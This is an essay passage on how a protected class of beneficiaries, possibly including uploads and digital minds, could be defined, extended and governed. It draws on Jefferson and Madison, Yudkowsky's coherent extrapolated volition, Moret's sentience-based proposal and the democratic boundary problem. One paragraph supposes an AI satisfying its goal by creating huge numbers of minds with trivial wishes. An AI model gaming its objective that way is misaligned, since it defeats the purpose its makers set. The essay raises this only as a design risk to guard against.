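Making a clause unamendable would be a disaster if the clause protected a wrong. In March 1861 the US Congress, hoping to avoid a civil war, approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. The war began before enough states had ratified it. Germany's dignity clause has a different weakness, because it cannot be amended but people there still dispute whom it covers.

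### A class that can grow but not shrink

A one-way rule lets people add beneficiaries but never remove them. The makers have to specify what may not shrink. Let *M*ₜ be the set of actual members at time *t*, and *D*ₜ the set of possible beings who would qualify under the definition then in force. The rule could protect either:

- *members*: anyone in *M*ₜ stays in the class until death;
- *criteria*: *D*ₜ ⊆ *D*ₜ₊₁, so anyone who would qualify today would also qualify tomorrow.

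Ireland's amendment would have been legal under a rule that protects existing members, but not under one that protects the criteria for membership. A guarantee to future children needs to protect the criteria, because otherwise people alive now could change them to exclude those children.

Neither version protects the value of membership. Suppose ten million beneficiaries share $400 billion a year equally, and a party with six million supporters admits ten million outsiders who have promised to vote for it. Everyone keeps their membership, but each existing member's income falls from $40,000 to $20,000, and the four million opponents' share of the vote falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

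Britain's House of Lords faced this threat in 1832, when it was blocking a bill to extend the vote. The king agreed to create enough new lords to outvote the bill's opponents. The opponents would have kept their seats, but they gave way rather than let the new lords in.

The one-way rule makes the problem worse because nobody can reverse an admission. A faction that wants to flood the class needs to win only once. If it has a 1 per cent chance of winning each year, it has about a 95 per cent chance of winning at least once in 300 years.

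The makers should therefore protect a minimum per person separately from membership. If the minimum costs *c* a year for each of *N* members, and the enforcer can draw on *R* a year, it should admit *n* newcomers only if:

- (*N* + *n*) × *c* ≤ *R*

If the minimum costs $40,000 per person and the enforcer can draw on $1 trillion, it can support 25 million people. The ten million members could therefore admit up to fifteen million more. *R* has to include private wealth above the minimum, because otherwise rich members could exclude outsiders by claiming that the fund is empty.

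No similar formula can protect a vote, because every new voter reduces everyone else's share. The makers can only limit what any majority may decide and how quickly admissions can change the electorate, as with the queue for copies.

The one-way rule also preserves mistaken admissions. If members admit ten million programs and scientists later prove that none is conscious, they remain rights-holders. An exception for fraud or error would help, but officials could abuse it. In 1909 the US government persuaded a court to cancel the naturalisation of the anarchist Emma Goldman's husband because of irregularities 25 years earlier. It did so to strip Goldman of the citizenship she had gained through him, and deported her ten years later. The text should set a short deadline for challenging any admission, after which the admission becomes final.

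### Expiry and renewal

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not burden their successors, and that the dead have no rights over it. He concluded that a law loses its authority once most of the adults alive when it passed have died.

Thomas Jefferson used a French table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died to work out how long it takes for half of a country's adults to die. He imagined a country where that many people are born each year and live to the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after that time.

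Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is worth much less to later generations than an expiry date. Factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct every proposal, so an old law can survive even when most people oppose it.

Madison's reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), raised practical objections. A government that people remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each renewal would encourage factions. If lawmakers missed a deadline, there might be no government at all. Property would lose value as the deadline approached, because nobody could be sure of keeping it. Madison also thought the living owe something for what the dead have left them. For example, a debt that paid for defence against an invasion benefits people not yet born, and it might take more than 19 years to repay.

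His worry about property also applies to a guaranteed income. A beneficiary could hardly take on a thirty-year mortgage if the income might stop in nineteen years.

Jefferson's calculation also depends on people dying at a steady rate. If medicine ended ageing and people had only a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, half the adults would still be alive after about 690 years, so their laws would remain in force that long. But in an electorate of copies that doubled every day, the people who had approved a law would be a minority after little more than a day, although none of them had died.

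MacAskill takes up Jefferson's idea in Forethought's essay on improving the future. He suggests that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, or after computers have done a certain amount of computation, which would suit a society of fast digital minds. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and these took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks expiry is most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, including on the rights of AIs.

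Intelsat's members still had bargaining power when they renegotiated, but a guarantee's beneficiaries might have none by the expiry date if machines have made their labour worthless.

Expiry could apply only to exclusions, which would keep its advantages. A clause that denied uploads an income would lapse after 20 years unless members renewed it, while nobody's existing income would ever come up for renewal. Because passing anything is difficult, this would put people who wanted to keep others out at a disadvantage. If an exclusion from voting lapsed, ten million copies could gain the vote overnight, so the deadline for voting exclusions should force a new decision without admitting anyone automatically.

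### Delegating the decision to improved judgment

Amendment and renewal depend on what people decide, and people may be ignorant or prejudiced. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's *volition*.

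Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to everybody:

- The AI models people's minds in as much detail as it needs.
- It predicts what they would want if they had more knowledge, more time to think, better control over themselves and a long time to talk to one another.
- It looks for wishes that agree. A strong wish of 10 per cent of people can outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 per cent, and it takes less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen.
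- It acts on the result, which could include replacing the whole procedure with a better one.

Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition as a way to give a superintelligence its first goal, not to interpret a list of beneficiaries. A guarantee could still use the method for a single question, such as whether to admit uploads, but nobody knows how to build it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, warns against trying it with the first advanced AI.

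The AI has to start from somebody's wishes, and Yudkowsky chose those of all humans who exist at the time. This *base* is a class fixed by date. Its members are the judges, but not necessarily the only beneficiaries. The table gives Arbital's main reasons for the choice. Cryonics patients are people frozen after legal death in the hope that doctors could one day revive them.

| Group | In the base? | Reasons |
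|---|---|---|
| The dead | No | The living are a simple group to agree on, and they can decide later to take the wishes of the dead into account |
| Other mammals | No | We may be wrong about how much they matter, and their improved wishes might be very strange |
| Intelligent aliens | No | Their wishes might be strange too, and they are not here to object |
| Young children and uncontacted tribes | Yes | They will live in the resulting future, and it seems unfair to ignore living people because they are powerless |
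| Cryonics patients, if doctors can revive them | Yes | They too will live in that future, and their relatives might object if the AI ignored them |

The main argument for a narrow base is that the people in it can widen it later. If chimpanzees deserve a say, people with better judgment will see this and give them one. If the makers wrongly include chimpanzees at the start, the chimpanzees' votes may help to keep the mistake in place. Yudkowsky therefore lets the majority decide, with improved judgment, whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees".

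Arbital goes further and argues that if almost nobody would choose to protect animals after such reflection, protecting them was not right in the first place. This follows only if we accept Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, in which what is right is what our improved selves would want. Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong whatever anybody wants can reply that people may be well informed after reflection and still be cruel.

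Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He still refuses to build in a bill of rights, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. Two other safeguards would give a few people a veto over everyone else. Yudkowsky would at most let a "Last Judge" look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but not change the outcome. Arbital suggests letting the improved judgment of the project's contributors approve or reject the outcome. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's judgment that would ignore everyone else if given the power.

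A locked-in guarantee could avoid the worst of this by delegating only the power to admit new rights-holders. The 80 per cent could then refuse to admit uploads, but they could not remove anyone or take away the minimum income. The makers might have chosen the wrong rights to protect, which is the risk Yudkowsky warned about, but people who fear a selfish majority have good reason to accept it.

### Objections to starting with existing humans

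Arbital describes "everyone now alive" as a Schelling point, meaning an option that people tend to settle on because it stands out. A reader disputes this in a comment on the page. One person might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and another every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich person might want influence in proportion to wealth, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. The reader adds that weighting everyone equally would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

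This is right about the principle, though the living have the practical advantage of being able to obstruct the project if it ignores them. That ability is a reason to bargain with them, but it isn't evidence that their interests matter more. It also doesn't explain why the base includes infants but not chimpanzees, since neither can obstruct anything.

The method also assumes part of the answer it is supposed to provide, because the AI must already know who the existing humans are before it can ask them who counts as human. If ten million copies of Ines were running when it began, it would have to decide whether to consult one mind or ten million about the rights of copies. The makers could avoid this case by fixing the base before anyone has uploaded, but they would still have to decide about embryos and patients who will never wake.

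The philosopher Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that the base should include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He asks us to imagine a version of CEV that consulted only men. We would reject it even though men might, after enough reflection, want to treat women as equals, because women's interests would count only as far as men cared about them. Moret thinks animals and digital minds would be even worse off under Yudkowsky's plan, because people care less about beings unlike themselves, as factory farming shows. He fears that a civilisation that ignored such beings could cause astronomical suffering, for example by running vast numbers of simulated minds.

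Arbital answers that a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting them. This may be true of cruelty for its own sake, but it is less reassuring when people benefit from the harm, as they do with cheap meat and might with simulated minds.

Under Moret's proposal, human wishes would hardly count if each insect had a non-negligible chance of being sentient and an equal say. By a common estimate, about ten quintillion insects are alive, more than a billion for every human. Moret argues that humans would have little to fear because nearly all these beings would care most about avoiding suffering. He may be right, but a human minority would still depend on the goodwill of a majority it did not understand, which is the situation he wants to spare animals.

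He guards against one form of manipulation. If the AI had to satisfy all the beings who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with trivial wishes and satisfy those. In his version, the beings who exist at each moment decide which new minds to create, and those minds join the base once they exist. He also doubts whether anyone should try the plan. A small error could lead the AI to create many digital minds without detecting that they were suffering, and opponents might react in ways that left animals worse off.

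Moret's comparison with men shows that protection from suffering should not depend on the goodwill of whoever is in the base, but not that every sentient being needs a say in who belongs to the class. The ban on cruelty to doubtful minds could also cover animals, while the choice of which of these beings should have an income or a vote could be left to improved human judgment.

### Who votes on admitting new voters?

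If members decide on admissions by an ordinary vote, somebody must first decide who may take part. A vote can't settle who the first voters are, because people would need to know who could take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius notes that the political scientist Robert Dahl, who did much of the early work on it, also called it "the problem of inclusion".

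In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted that every people could define itself. Dahl objected in 1989 that a ruling party could then call itself "the people", exclude everyone else and claim to be a democracy. The same objection applies to a guarantee if its current beneficiaries make the final decision on who joins them.

Existing voters also have a reason to keep newcomers out, as Bristol Bay's shareholders did. Goodin gives a British example in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*. Before the 1832 reform, a radical newspaper predicted that middle-class people would help workers to win the vote once they had it themselves. Instead, they became more attached to the institutions they had attacked. In Switzerland, only men could decide whether women should vote in national elections. About two-thirds of those who took part voted no in 1959, and about two-thirds voted yes in 1971.

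Letting the claimants vote would be no better. Suppose ten million members vote on admitting 4.7 million uploads, and only 27 per cent of the members are in favour. If the uploads can take part and all vote yes, they win by 7.4 million to 7.3 million. Anyone who could make enough uploads could get them admitted this way.

According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017), Warren traces its appeal to the idea that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. But we can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know the outcome, which depends on who votes. Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Admitting uploads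 would affect the uploads, every current member and everyone born later, so the principle gives all of them a say, but it provides no method for counting copies or consulting the unborn.

The narrower *all-subjected principle* gives a vote to everyone who has to obey the law. Vuko Andrić defends it in a collection by Goodin, Miller and colleagues, which also has a chapter on whether AIs could belong to an electorate. An enforcer that policed every computer would subject every digital mind to its rules. Under this principle, any digital mind that could understand and follow a law would then have a claim to a vote, including AIs that were never human.

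Some theorists accept that any boundary is partly arbitrary and limit what the people inside it may do to outsiders. This suits a locked-in guarantee, because the enforcer doesn't have to give excluded beings a vote to block laws that harm them. But exclusion may itself be the harm, as it was for Swiss women when they were denied the vote.

Outside review can help when existing members refuse to admit others. Men in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused women a vote in the canton's affairs until the country's highest court overruled them in 1990. A guarantee could let members vote on admissions but allow claimants to appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal would judge refusals by the guarantee's stated purpose, within the limits on cost and on the number of new voters. The guarantee's makers would still have to choose the first members and judges without a vote that everyone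 could accept as fair.

Madison saw the same difficulty in majority rule. People born into a society never agreed to let the majority decide, and asking each of them would be impractical, so he inferred their consent from the absence of objection. That inference is weak for a paused upload or an AI trained not to complain. The guarantee's makers should therefore give excluded beings a right to petition the tribunal, and appoint an advocate for those that cannot speak for themselves.
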